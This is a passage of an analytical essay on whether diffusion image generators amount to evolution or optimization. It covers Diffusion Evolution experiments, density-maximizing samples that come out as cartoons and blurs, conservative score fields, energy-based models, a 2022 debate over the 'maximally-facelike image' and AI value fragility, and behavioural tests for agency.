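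Suppose there are two members, one at 0 with Q = 0.2 and a fitter one at 1 with Q = 0.8. At a = 0.5, the target for the member at 0 is 0.71, so its fitter neighbour pulls it strongly. At a = 0.95, with the same positions and fitness, the target is 0.0003, because the neighbour is now too far away to have much effect. The algorithm can therefore keep groups on several peaks of the fitness function instead of gathering all members on one.

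### What the experiments tested

Zhang and colleagues tried Diffusion Evolution on five standard two-variable fitness functions and on versions of one of them, the Rastrigin function, with up to 256 variables. They used a population of 512 for 25 iterations and repeated every experiment 100 times. They gave one rival method, OpenES, 1,000 steps because it converges slowly. They rescaled fitness so that the best possible value is 1. To measure diversity, they took the 64 fittest members, divided the space into grid cells and computed the entropy of their distribution over the cells. The entropy is 0 if all 64 are in one cell and 6 if they are all in different cells.

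On the Himmelblau function, which has four equally good optima, Diffusion Evolution scored 5.23 for diversity and 0.96 for fitness. CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm that moves and reshapes a single cloud of candidates, scored 0.00 and 1.00. Its best candidates all ended up exactly at one optimum.

| Fitness function (variables) | Diffusion Evolution | Latent version | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
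|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelblau (2) | 5.23, 0.96 | 4.95, 0.89 | 0.00, 1.00 | 6.00, 0.28 |
| Rosenbrock (2) | 5.86, 0.88 | 5.64, 0.92 | 0.00, 1.00 | 6.00, 0.77 |
| Rastrigin (2) | 5.79, 0.64 | 5.34, 0.62 | 5.70, 0.57 | 5.95, 0.61 |
| Rastrigin (32) | 5.84, 0.02 | 6.00, 0.19 | 4.54, 0.01 | 5.94, 0.02 |
| Rastrigin (256) | 5.84, 0.00 | 6.00, 0.15 | 2.41, 0.00 | 5.95, 0.00 |

*Each cell gives diversity, then average fitness, of the 64 fittest members.*

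Diversity doesn't help on the Rosenbrock function, which has a single optimum. CMA-ES puts all its solutions there, while Diffusion Evolution spreads them out and loses fitness. MAP-Elites, a method designed to keep many different solutions, also beats Diffusion Evolution on all five two-variable functions by a score that combines quality and diversity. Diffusion Evolution also depends on the choice of g. Zhang and colleagues' version measures how far a candidate's fitness is from a target, which they set to the best possible value, but in many practical problems nobody knows that value beforehand.

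With 256 variables, fitness falls to 0.00 for Diffusion Evolution and every other method except the latent version. Zhang and colleagues explain that distances between members grow with the number of variables, so each member responds to fewer of the others. For two typical members of the random starting population in d dimensions, the weight K that a member gives itself is about exp(√a · d / (1 − a)) times the weight it gives the other. With d = 256 and a = 0.01, when almost everything is still noise, this factor is more than a hundred billion, which differences in fitness can hardly offset. The latent version avoids this by randomly projecting the members into two dimensions and measuring distances there, and it reaches a fitness of 0.15.

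Zhang and colleagues also evolved small neural networks to balance a pole on a moving cart. A run ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart goes too far to one side, and the highest score is 500 time steps. The latent version solved the task in 10 generations with a 58-parameter controller. Its success rate was 96.4 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for plain Diffusion Evolution and 5.9 per cent for CMA-ES, though CMA-ES might have done better with more time. The latent version also worked with a 17,410-parameter controller, but less reliably.

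These are respectable results for a new evolutionary algorithm. But none of the experiments used a trained denoiser, and the neural networks in the pole experiment are the candidates being evolved. Zhang and colleagues say their procedure works "without relying on neural networks at all". The experiments therefore show that replacing the denoiser in a diffusion sampler with a fitness-weighted average over a population can produce a good evolutionary algorithm. They did not test whether a sampler with its original denoiser is also an evolutionary algorithm.

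### Looking for the ingredients in an image generator

A run of Diffusion Evolution with a population of 512 and 25 iterations evaluates the fitness function 12,800 times. Stable Diffusion's sampler never evaluates a fitness function. Zhang and colleagues can reply that probability density plays the role of fitness, and the denoiser does estimate the direction in which density rises. However, it estimates this for one image and changes that image accordingly, while selection in the ordinary sense needs at least one other image that could have done better or worse.

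Images in a batch don't compete with each other either, because each comes from a separate run. In Diffusion Evolution, removing seven of eight members of the population would change where the remaining one moves, because its target is an average over all eight.

With only one member, the formula for the target reduces to

x̂_0 = (Q_1 · K_1 · x_1) / (Q_1 · K_1) = x_1

and fitness cancels. The member's target is its own position, however good or bad that position is. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows directly from their formula. In the two-number example from earlier, an ideal denoiser took a sampler from x = 0.30 to a data point at +1 in three noiseless steps. A lone member of a Diffusion Evolution population that starts at 0.30 and takes the same three steps ends at 0.33, and it would do so for any fitness function. An image generator works perfectly well on a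 single image, so its guidance must come from somewhere other than a population of companions.

It comes from the training data, which suggests a better defence of the equivalence. The ideal denoiser's estimate is a weighted average of the training images, and its formula is the one above with the training images as x_1 to x_N and the same Q for each. On this view, the training images are a population competing to determine the output. Nearly all the weight does go to one image at low noise, which gives this some support. But the population never changes during denoising, because no image mutates or has descendants. The images are also equally fit, except that one appearing twice in the training set gets twice the weight. Which image wins depends more on the random starting noise than on fitness.

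The comparison between added noise and mutation is stronger, since both are undirected in the biologists' sense. But an image generator can work without added noise, as Song and colleagues' sampler does when s = 0. Zhang and colleagues' formula also allows a setting of zero, so they may not regard mutation as essential, although they used full noise in most experiments. In biology, a population without mutation eventually runs out of variants to select from, but an image generator gets its variety from the starting noise. When the sampler adds fresh noise, it puts back less of the estimated noise, so that the two together always have variance 1 − b, where b is the next signal level, and the image doesn't become noisier overall.

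Diffusion Evolution is unusual in that each of its 512 members has exactly one successor, so no member dies out and none multiplies. Fitter members only have more influence on every member's target. I would not count this against Zhang and colleagues, because recognized evolutionary algorithms differ a lot in how they produce successors. *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion-Model Evolutionary Strategy* (Hartl, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that some sample each new generation from a probability model fitted to earlier ones, without copying individuals. Diffusion Evolution is an evolutionary algorithm by the field's standards because it scores a population and uses the scores to produce the next one, whereas a trained image generator does neither.

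### Follow-ups that add selection

Hartl and colleagues use a neural diffusion model. They score a set of candidates, train the model on the scored candidates and have it generate new ones, which they score and add to the training data before repeating the cycle. They don't pretrain the model on existing data, so everything it learns comes from the search. They can also request particular traits, such as steering the cart to a chosen place while balancing the pole, without changing the fitness function. This is plainly evolution, but selection happens when the program scores candidates and retrains the model, while the diffusion model handles reproduction by generating new candidates. ICLR's *Benedikt Hartl*, a conference page on a closely related method called HADES, still describes the original Diffusion Evolution as "model-free".

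In one method from Uehara and colleagues, a program adds noise to existing designs, such as proteins, denoises them with guidance from a reward, and keeps the designs that score well. They call this a variant of evolutionary algorithms, with the noising and denoising as the mutation step. So denoising is selection for Zhang and colleagues, reproduction for Hartl and colleagues, and part of mutation for Uehara and colleagues. All three can be reasonable descriptions of larger systems. But if denoising were an evolutionary algorithm by itself, we would expect more agreement about which part of evolution it is.

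Kumada, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026), in *Diffusion Crossover*, accept Zhang and colleagues' result and try to use it to breed pictures. They remark that diffusion models "assume one output per noise sample", which makes it hard to combine two parents. They therefore treat the starting noise, together with all the noise the sampler later adds, as a picture's genes. A user picks two generated pictures as parents. The program blends the parents' noise for the first part of a new run and draws fresh noise for the rest, so that the children resemble both parents but vary. As the search goes on, the program uses the blended noise for more of each run, and the children become more like their parents. Kumada and colleagues trained models on handwritten fives and on pictures of sofas, and they report smooth transitions from one parent to the other.

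In this scheme a generation is a complete run of the sampler, whereas for Zhang and colleagues it is a single denoising step. If the noise is a set of genes and the finished picture is the organism, a run is more like the growth of an embryo than the evolution of a species. Hartl and colleagues also compare the gradual error correction in diffusion models with computer models of how multicellular organisms grow. Growth seems to me the better comparison for an ordinary image generator, because it happens to one individual and needs no competitors.

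Selection can also happen within a run if someone programs it. *Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with the first mathematical link between diffusion and evolution, then adds a population of candidates at each denoising step. An algorithm searches this population for candidates whose diagnosis is uncertain, since these should be the most informative to learn from, and penalizes any whose features are too far from the intended category. This system does evolve images while denoising them, but it needs extra code for the candidates and their scores, which an ordinary sampler lacks.

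### One-step generators

Engineers can also remove the steps. With s = 0, each starting noise leads to exactly one picture, so they can run a diffusion model many times, record the pairs of noise and picture, and train a second network to turn the noise into the picture in a single pass. This is one form of distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the results of a slower "teacher". The student has no series of noisy images that could count as generations. If it makes the same pictures as its teacher, then denoising step by step is not the only way to make them.

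One reply is that a search can be compressed into a direct mapping. A chess program that looks up endgame moves in a table does no searching, but building the table required searching a great many positions. Similarly, a one-step student might have learned the results of an evolutionary process.

In *EmoDM*, Yan and Jin (2024) trained a diffusion model on recorded runs of an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm was solving problems with several conflicting objectives, such as designs that should be both cheap and strong. The model was trained on the runs in reverse order, with the last generation as clean data and the random first generation as pure noise. Given a new problem, it starts from random candidates and moves them towards good solutions "without further evolutionary search". It still uses the objectives at a few steps to find the recorded problem most like the new one, but it needs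 far fewer evaluations than the original algorithm. Yan and Jin report competitive results on problems with up to 5,000 variables.

I think this reply succeeds against a quick argument from distillation, because the existence of a one-step student doesn't show whether its teacher was searching. But the reply also requires that there was a search to compress. *EmoDM* had one, with a population and objective values in every recorded generation. The corresponding recordings for an image generator are photographs with random noise added, and adding the noise involves no selection. So compression could explain why an evolutionary process is no longer visible, but it gives us no reason to think there was one.

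### Bayes' rule and the replicator equation

The derivation also raises a more general difficulty. Fitness enters it through Bayes' rule, and Bayes' rule has the same form as a basic equation of natural selection. This is the replicator equation. If x_i is the share of type i in a population, f_i its fitness and f̄ the average fitness, then the share in the next generation is

x_i′ = x_i · f_i / f̄

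Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matches the replicator equation term by term with Bayes' rule. A type's current share of the population corresponds to a hypothesis's prior probability, its fitness to the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and its new share to the hypothesis's updated probability. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently found that updating "corresponds to the action of natural selection, without variation".

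Suppose a spam filter gives an email a 40 per cent chance of being spam, then finds a word that is 20 times as common in spam as in other mail. Its new estimate is 0.4 × 20 / (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 1), or 93 per cent. By the same arithmetic, if 40 per cent of a population belongs to a type that is 20 times as fit as the rest, that type makes up 93 per cent of the next generation. Harper emphasizes that the replicator equation needs no biological assumptions. If savings accounts pay different interest rates, each account's share of the total money also follows the equation.

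This makes the equivalence between diffusion and evolution less surprising and less informative. If weighting candidates by Bayes' rule is enough for selection, then the ideal denoiser performs selection, but so do the spam filter and a person working out which number is on a blurred licence plate. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) extends the correspondence to mutation, which Zhang and colleagues also include in their account. The replicator equation with mutation corresponds to prediction in a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical tool for tracking a changing state that can't be observed directly. A program that tracks an aircraft by radar works in this general way, though few people would call it an evolutionary algorithm. It updates its estimate with each echo, then spreads the estimate out a little because the aircraft may have turned.

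The formula doesn't determine which factor is fitness. Zhang and colleagues treat the prior probability as fitness and nearness to the noisy point as reproductive isolation. In Harper's correspondence, fitness is the probability of the evidence, which for a denoiser is the nearness term. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, both readings give the same estimate. The evolutionary labels describe the calculation but don't change which picture we would predict.

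Mathematicians and biologists still find the correspondence useful. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026), for instance, uses it to study games in which the replicator equation does the Bayesian updating. But Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, objects to treating evolution as Bayesian learning on the basis of this correspondence. He notes that the match with Bayes' rule is exact only for selection in infinite populations without mutation, and that many systems have the same form without being examples of inference. By the same reasoning, many systems with this form are not examples of evolution.

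Iacovacci proposes a stricter account, in which each mutation is a natural experiment. The parent is the control, the mutant offspring receives the treatment, and selection tends to keep mutations that don't reduce fitness. He works this out only for simple asexual organisms in a constant environment, but it gives us a sharper test than comparing the form of equations. A diffusion sampler has no such control, since it never compares the image before and after adding fresh noise. If the noise does damage, later denoising steps can repair it only by altering the damaged image, whereas under natural selection the damaged individual stays as it is and others have more offspring.

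## Testing whether denoising maximizes an objective

A system can optimize without evolving, as training does when it follows the slope of a loss without needing a population. An ideal denoiser also follows a slope, since its correction points along the score, towards more probable images. An image generator might therefore be climbing towards the most probable image, with probability as its objective. If so, its outputs should be unusually probable images, and its steps should all increase some single quantity.

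### Sampling and maximizing

Sampling from a distribution means drawing outputs in proportion to their probability, while maximizing an objective means returning the output that scores highest on it. Suppose the data are single numbers that cluster around −1 and +1 in two equally narrow bell curves (standard deviation 0.1), with 90 per cent of them near −1. A system that maximizes probability density returns −1 every time. Over 1,000 runs, a perfect sampler returns about 900 numbers near −1 and 100 near +1.

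A simple hill-climbing program does neither. It starts at a random point and follows the slope of the data's density up to the peak on its side of the valley at about 0.01. If its starting points come from a standard normal distribution, it reaches +1 in almost half its runs, although only a tenth of the data are there.

A noiseless diffusion sampler with an ideal denoiser and very small steps produces outputs in the right proportions. In one dimension its paths cannot cross, so the highest tenth of the starting values becomes the highest tenth of the outputs. Every start above about 1.28 ends near +1, and every lower start, even one at exactly +1, ends near −1. Using more, smaller steps brings the split closer to 90 to 10, whereas a maximizer given more computation would get closer to the taller peak.

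The taller peak may contain less of the data. If the cluster at +1 were a tenth as wide, its peak would be slightly taller than the one at −1, because height is proportional to weight divided by width (0.1/0.01 = 10, against 0.9/0.1 = 9). A maximizer would then always return +1, while a sampler would still return a value near +1 one time in ten.

The position of the peak also depends on the scale of measurement. If the logarithm of a lamp's brightness follows a standard normal distribution, its most probable value is 0, or a brightness of 1. But the density of the brightness itself peaks at 0.37. Sampling does not have this problem, since half the samples are brighter than 1 on either scale. Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, so its most probable image could depend on whether we measure density before or after the expansion into pixels.

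With many dimensions, the most probable point can be unlike any sample. For example, a 100 by 100 greyscale picture whose 10,000 pixel values are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution will almost certainly look like television static. The log density of a picture x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so the most probable picture has every value at zero and is a uniform grey square. But the squared length of a sample is a sum of 10,000 terms that average one, so it is close to 10,000. The sample is therefore about 100 units from the grey square, and its log density is about 5,000 lower. Fewer than one in 10^1381 samples would be within 50 units. Although the density is highest at the grey square, practically all samples are about 100 units away because there is far more volume at that distance.

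Suppose a diffusion model has learned to produce this static perfectly. Adding normal noise to normal data leaves the distribution as it was, so at every noise level the score at any picture x is −x, and it points straight at the grey square. But a noiseless sampler with very small steps returns its starting noise unchanged, because each step also rescales the picture to allow for the falling noise level, and this pushes the picture outwards as hard as the score pulls it in. In the random sampler of Ho and colleagues, the score pulls twice as hard, and the fresh noise offsets the extra pull. Both samplers use the score at every step, but the final picture is typically no more probable than the noise it came from.

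### What the most probable images look like

Replacing the fresh noise z with zero, while keeping the random sampler's coefficients, makes the loop climb towards higher density. In the static example, noise no longer balances the stronger pull of the score, so the picture fades towards grey. If the change takes effect when the signal level is 0.01, the final picture is only 10 units from the grey square, and its log density is 50 below the maximum instead of 5,000.

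In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) apply this change to real image models. They run an ordinary sampler down to a chosen noise level, then finish without adding new noise and with the score at full weight. For normally distributed data, they prove that the result closely approximates the most probable clean image given the noisy one. For photographs, they use this method only as a shortcut, because they estimate that each step of their exact method would take roughly 400,000 times as much computation as one evaluation of the score for images of 256 by 256 pixels.

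The shortcut finds much denser images than ordinary sampling does. In a test on CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared its results with 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy images, and no ordinary completion had a higher density. They also measured average densities for several models:

| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 pixels | 4.23 | 0.46 |
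| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Churches, 256 by 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |
| Faces, 256 by 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |

*Negative log density in bits per value, so lower means more probable. The last column gives the lowest average among the noise levels tried.*

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a difference of about 5 bits per value makes the high-density faces roughly 2^987,000 times as dense as the ordinary ones. The high-density faces are much worse pictures. When the change takes effect at a high noise level, the result tends to be a blank image. At moderate noise levels it looks like a cartoon, and at low ones it is a blur. The training data contained no cartoons. Karczewski and colleagues found similar cartoons and blurs with Stable Diffusion 2.1, even when they began each prompt with "A photo of".

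The likely reason is that these images contain little detail. Blurring real photographs of faces always increased their density, and stronger blurring increased it more. The model's density estimates also had a 97 per cent correlation with the amount of information in an image, measured by the size of its compressed PNG file. The 1,344 images compared included some very blurry ones, which probably raised the correlation. But the explanation fits the example of the narrow cluster. A plain image has few small details that could vary, so its probability is concentrated in a small space, and its density can be extremely high even if almost nobody photographs anything like it.

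A face generator that maximized probability would therefore produce blurs and cartoons instead of the faces that ordinary samplers produce. *Devil is in the Details* (2025), a follow-up by Karczewski and co-authors, notes that the common sampling strategies "do not optimise for sample density" and introduces a method for controlling it. Very low density produces broken images, so good pictures lie between the two extremes.

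These densities are the models' own estimates, and the shortcut may miss images with even higher density. The results still refute the claim that the sampler maximizes the model's density, because one image denser than the sampler's output is enough to do so, and Karczewski and colleagues routinely found such images. Their experiment also shows that the same trained denoiser can be used either to sample or to come close to maximizing density, depending on a few lines of code in the loop that runs it. We therefore could not tell which of these the whole system does by examining the denoiser's weights alone.

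### Whether there is a single quantity to climb

Someone might reply that the steps do climb, but that they climb something other than probability, such as realism. There is a mathematical test for whether any such quantity exists. Think of the denoiser's correction as an arrow F attached to every possible image. The arrows are the slopes of a single height function only if, for every pair of pixel values i and j,

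∂F_i/∂x_j = ∂F_j/∂x_i

Both sides would be the same second derivative of the height, taken in a different order. The table of all these derivatives is called the Jacobian, and the condition is that it must be symmetric.

For example, the field F(x, y) = (−x, −y) passes and is the slope of −(x² + y²)/2. The field F(x, y) = (−x − y, x − y) fails because its first component falls by 1 for each unit increase in y, while its second component rises by 1 for each unit increase in x. Its arrows spiral in towards the origin, and no landscape has these arrows as its slopes.

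Some quantity can still improve along a field that fails the test. A point following the spiral, for example, gets steadily closer to the origin, though not by the steepest route. But no quantity can keep increasing along a field that only goes round in circles, such as (−y, x), because following the arrows leads back to the start, where the quantity has its original value.

The spiral is a special case of a counterexample by Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*. The arrows (−x, −y) are the score of a standard normal distribution in two dimensions. Adding (−y, x) moves points around circles on which the density is constant, and as many points arrive at each place as leave it. A sampler that uses the spiral instead of the true score therefore produces exactly the right distribution, although the spiral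 is not the slope of anything. In general, an extra field r does no harm if

div r + r · ∇log p = 0

where div r measures how far the arrows of r spread apart. Horvat and Pfister conclude that a denoiser need not follow the slope of any function to sample perfectly. Nor is it enough if it does, since a network that always outputs zero follows the slope of a flat landscape and is useless.

Engineers can guarantee that a model passes the test by having the network output a single number and using the gradient of that number as the score. According to Horvat and Pfister, Salimans and Ho found in 2021 that this produces images of similar quality but takes more computing, and most developers since have left their networks unrestricted. Later researchers disagree about whether the restriction improves samples. Chao and colleagues observed that unrestricted networks may produce worse samples but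 better density estimates, while Wenliang and Moran expected the restriction to do little to improve samples. Saremi showed in 2019 that an unrestricted network is an exact gradient only if its weights meet a very demanding condition.

We should therefore expect trained denoisers to fail the test at least slightly, and the failure can matter. Horvat and Pfister trained two small models, only one of them restricted to be a gradient, on data that filled a two-dimensional plane inside a five-dimensional space. By calculating how small changes in the starting noise grow or shrink during sampling, they could recover the data's dimension, two, from the restricted model but not from the unrestricted one. We can't infer much from such a small experiment about how far Stable Diffusion's denoiser departs from a gradient.

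A perfect denoiser would pass the test at every noise level, but its score would follow the slope of a different function of the image at each level, so no single function would account for a whole run. In the earlier example with two data points, the score at x = 0.30 points slightly away from +1 when a = 0.5 and strongly towards it when a = 0.8.

### How a distribution can improve when its samples do not

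Sampling does reduce one quantity, but it is a property of many runs taken together. It is easiest to see in Langevin dynamics, the procedure that Ho and colleagues' sampler resembles. For a fixed target density p and a small step size δ, each step is

x_next = x + δ · ∇log p(x) + √(2δ) · z

where z is fresh noise. Imagine running a great many copies of this procedure at once, and let q be the density of the copies. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much q differs from p, is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over the copies. It is zero only when the two densities are the same. As the steps get very small, it changes at the rate

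d KL/dt = −(average over the copies of ‖∇log p(x) − ∇log q(x)‖²)

The right-hand side is never positive, so the divergence never increases. The score moves each copy in the direction ∇log p, and random noise spreads the copies from crowded places to empty ones, which has the same overall effect as moving each copy in the direction −∇log q. Together, these movements follow the steepest descent of the KL divergence, in the sense mathematicians use for moving distributions.

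Suppose p is a standard normal distribution and all the copies start near its peak, with a variance of only 0.01:

| Time | Variance of the copies | KL divergence | Average log density, compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.81 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| Much later | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

The distribution gets closer to p throughout, even though the average copy becomes less probable. The copies began too close together, so to match p they had to spread out and move away from the peak. In the static example, with 10,000 dimensions, the average log density would fall by almost 5,000.

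No copy could use the KL divergence as a goal, because calculating it requires q and a single copy has no information about the others. Similarly, the entropy of perfume increases as it spreads through a room, although no molecule is moving toward a goal. A perfect diffusion sampler has no divergence to reduce, because the distribution of its runs matches the correct density p_t at every noise level.

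### Generators with an energy function

Some generators do have a single quantity to improve. An energy-based model gives each possible output x a number E(x), its energy, and defines the probability density as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

so that low energy means high probability. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is usually impossible to calculate. However, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that Z has no effect on the score, which is just −∇E(x). An energy-based model and a denoiser can therefore both provide a slope, but with an energy-based model we can also ask how good any particular output is.

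*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) distinguishes energy-based models, which need an explicit energy, from score-based models, which learn the slope without necessarily specifying an energy. The difference matters for optimization because methods that adapt their step size have to evaluate their objective at each iteration to ensure that they converge. *Convergence Properties of Score-Based Models for Linear Inverse Problems Using Graduated Optimisation* (2024) notes that ordinary score models can't provide the objective's value, and instead uses an energy-based network, which requires more computation.

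The models in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) take a question and a candidate answer and output one number, the energy of the pair. The program starts with an initial answer, calculates how small changes to it would affect the energy, and adjusts the answer to lower the energy. This is much closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer than an image sampler is, because the model has an explicit objective and the program uses it to revise the answer. The program holds only one answer at a time, so whether this is a search depends on whether gradient descent counts as one. The paper describes diffusion models as predicting the gradient of an energy. That is accurate for an ideal denoiser at one noise level, but it leaves out that the energy function changes with the noise level and that the model doesn't output the energy itself.

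Wang and Du (2025), in *Equilibrium Matching*, develop a method that falls between the two. They mix an image x with noise e in the proportions γ and 1 − γ, and train a network f to output

(e − x) · c(γ)

where c(γ) shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The output is then an arrow pointing from the image towards the noise, and it vanishes at real images. The network doesn't receive γ as an input, so there is only one arrow for each point, not a different one for each noise level. To generate an image, the program starts from noise and repeatedly takes a step against the arrow:

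x_next = x − η · f(x)

The program can change the step size η freely, as in ordinary gradient descent, whereas a comparable flow-matching model produces much worse pictures if its steps are even slightly too large or too small. (Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion that learns to move from noise to data along straight lines.) The program can also stop when the arrow becomes short. In one test, this cut computation to 40 per cent of the usual amount and raised the FID only from 32.85 to 33.79. An ordinary diffusion sampler stops when its schedule runs out, so in this respect the new method looks much more like a process that tries to reach a goal.

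Wang and Du's network also recovers better from an unusual start. When given partly noisy photographs without their noise levels, it scored an FID of 20.2 at one intermediate level, compared with 164.2 for a flow-matching model that also lacked this information. The flow-matching model needed the true noise level to reach 20.2. For full-size generation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the new method scored 1.90 and flow matching 2.06, so descending a fixed landscape doesn't appear to harm picture quality.

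It is less certain whether f is the slope of a single energy function. Wang and Du checked the symmetry of its Jacobian at a sample of points and found an average asymmetry below 0.0004, which they take to mean that an energy function approximately exists. That value depends on the scale of the network's outputs, so it is hard to interpret without a comparison. They also trained networks that calculate an explicit energy, which guarantees a symmetric Jacobian, but the FID worsened from 57.54 to 73.40 for one version and 75.53 for another. Starting from an already trained network limited the increase, giving an FID of 63.93. They attribute the worse scores to the difficulty of training such networks. In an explicit-energy version, the average energy did fall smoothly as images formed.

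Even so, each run descends only to a low point it can reach from its starting noise, so it doesn't maximize over all images, and different starts produce different pictures. Low energy also needn't mean high probability, because Wang and Du designed the landscape to be flat at real images rather than deriving it from the density of the data. Their theory doesn't guarantee that outputs appear in the right proportions either. In the 90 to 10 example, descending a fixed landscape would divide the runs according to the sizes of the two valleys, not the proportions in the data. Their measurements suggest that the variety is about right in practice, with a recall (the share of the range of real images that the outputs cover) of 0.609, against 0.597 for flow matching.

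### The dispute over the most face-like image

A 2022 argument about AI risk centred on the difference between sampling and maximizing. A well-known worry is that human values are fragile, so an AI that learned nearly all of them but missed something important might bring about a terrible future. The AI researcher Katja Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look normal. Yet image generators learn what faces look like from examples and produce convincing ones.

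Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that he would be impressed when the "maximally-facelike image" looked human. He argued that an AI pursuing its values would look for the highest-scoring outcomes rather than typical ones, so a learned model's behavior at its extreme would matter.

People in the discussion that followed disagreed about what the phrase meant. One took it to mean the picture that a generator makes from its most probable random input, in which every number is zero. They posted the result from StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN, and it was a normal face. But the most probable input doesn't necessarily produce the most probable picture, for the same reason that the most probable log brightness didn't give the most probable brightness. The result also may not apply to diffusion models, because *Devil is in the Details* reports that scaling their starting noise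 up or down changes the amount of detail in the picture.

Others took Soares to mean the image that gets the highest score from a face detector, or from the discriminator used to train a GAN. They expected a search for this image to find something horrifying. One of them admitted they had not tried it, but both sides accepted that adjusting an image to raise its classifier score tends to produce strange pictures. DeepDream, an early program that did this, was notorious for them.

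A defender of Grace's analogy replied that diffusion models don't work like this. Using more computing to sample, or to train a larger model, makes the pictures more realistic without making them more extremely face-like. The defender is right about sampling, since extra steps only bring the outputs closer to the learned distribution. The reply also fits later results from Karczewski and colleagues, who found that the images with the highest probability density under a model trained on faces were cartoons and blurs. Soares was therefore right to be suspicious of the maximum, but ordinary sampling never reaches it. However, the experiment maximized probability, which is different from resemblance to a face, since a blurred face is hardly more face-like than a sharp one.

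The critics mostly accepted this description of diffusion models but argued that it made the analogy fail. Producing typical faces only requires a model of typical faces. Producing an essay better than any in the training data requires a way to recognize excellent essays that still works under a search powerful enough to find its mistakes, and that is much harder to learn. A model that samples the actions people would take is limited to plans people would think of, and it copies their errors. On this view, systems that have to outperform their training data need maximization, which brings back the problem with the highest-scoring face.

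The defender answered that a system could sample from *good* essays instead of maximizing a score for goodness. A planning system could also learn from simulated futures, so that human plans wouldn't limit it, and developers could keep improving the part that judges plans along with the part that generates them. One critic objected that staying close to familiar examples sacrifices quality for typicality, which works for faces because most of the faces we want are typical. The critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would be very hard to steer towards good faces.

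A later exchange considered sampling only the good outputs, using the example of a video game in which random button presses beat the first boss once in 10^100 attempts. If a model had learned the exact distribution of random play, we could sample from only the winning games and get a sequence of presses that wins. Sampling under a condition so rarely met would amount to optimization. But a million recordings of random play would almost certainly contain no wins, so the model could learn almost nothing from them about what a winning game looks like. Its answer would depend on how well it generalized, and someone would have to find some winning games first to make its answers reliable.

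## Testing for goals from behaviour alone

An ordinary diffusion sampler does not maximize probability, but a system can aim at a maximum without reaching it. A chess player who loses half her games may be trying to win all of them. We attribute that goal to her based only on how she plays. Several researchers have tried to turn this practice into a test for machines.

### The intentional stance

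Dennett calls this practice the intentional stance. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it would believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. The alternative is the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it means to attribute beliefs and wants. On one view, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether she has a virus, which is an internal fact that observers can only guess at. On the other, which Dennett calls interpretationism, it is more like asking whether she has style or talent.

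Dennett takes something from each view. He thinks the patterns are objective, but only someone who uses the strategy will notice them. In a passage reproduced in *The intentional stance*, he writes that these patterns absorb "physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random". If a commuter's usual road is closed, she takes another, and the prediction that she will get to work still comes true.

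On this account, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps predict what it does. A bottle cap has no goal in this sense, because we can predict its behaviour just as well from physics alone.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They consider two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A *device* follows a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. An *agent* has a goal and usually does what is best for achieving it. There are many possible devices and many possible agents, so the observer averages over each kind, weighting every candidate by its prior probability. Let M_d be the average probability that the devices give to the observed behaviour, and M_g the average for the agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

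P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of a mistake at each step.

| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Verdict |
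|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92 per cent) |

*The cost is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so the lower cost is the better explanation.*

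For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 900 to one in favour of an agent. The 66-step path is far from optimal, but it also counts as an agent's because that balloon is hard to reach by accident.

The verdicts depend on which explanations the observer allows. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. Without goal switching, the agent explanation's score worsens to 92.1 and the device explanation wins. The wall-following triangle could not be classed as an agent that wants to avoid walls, because all four available goals were balloons. A fair four-sided die would explain the random moves better than either an agent or a device, with a score of 138.6, but the calculation allows only those two explanations, so it gives a 92 per cent chance of a device.

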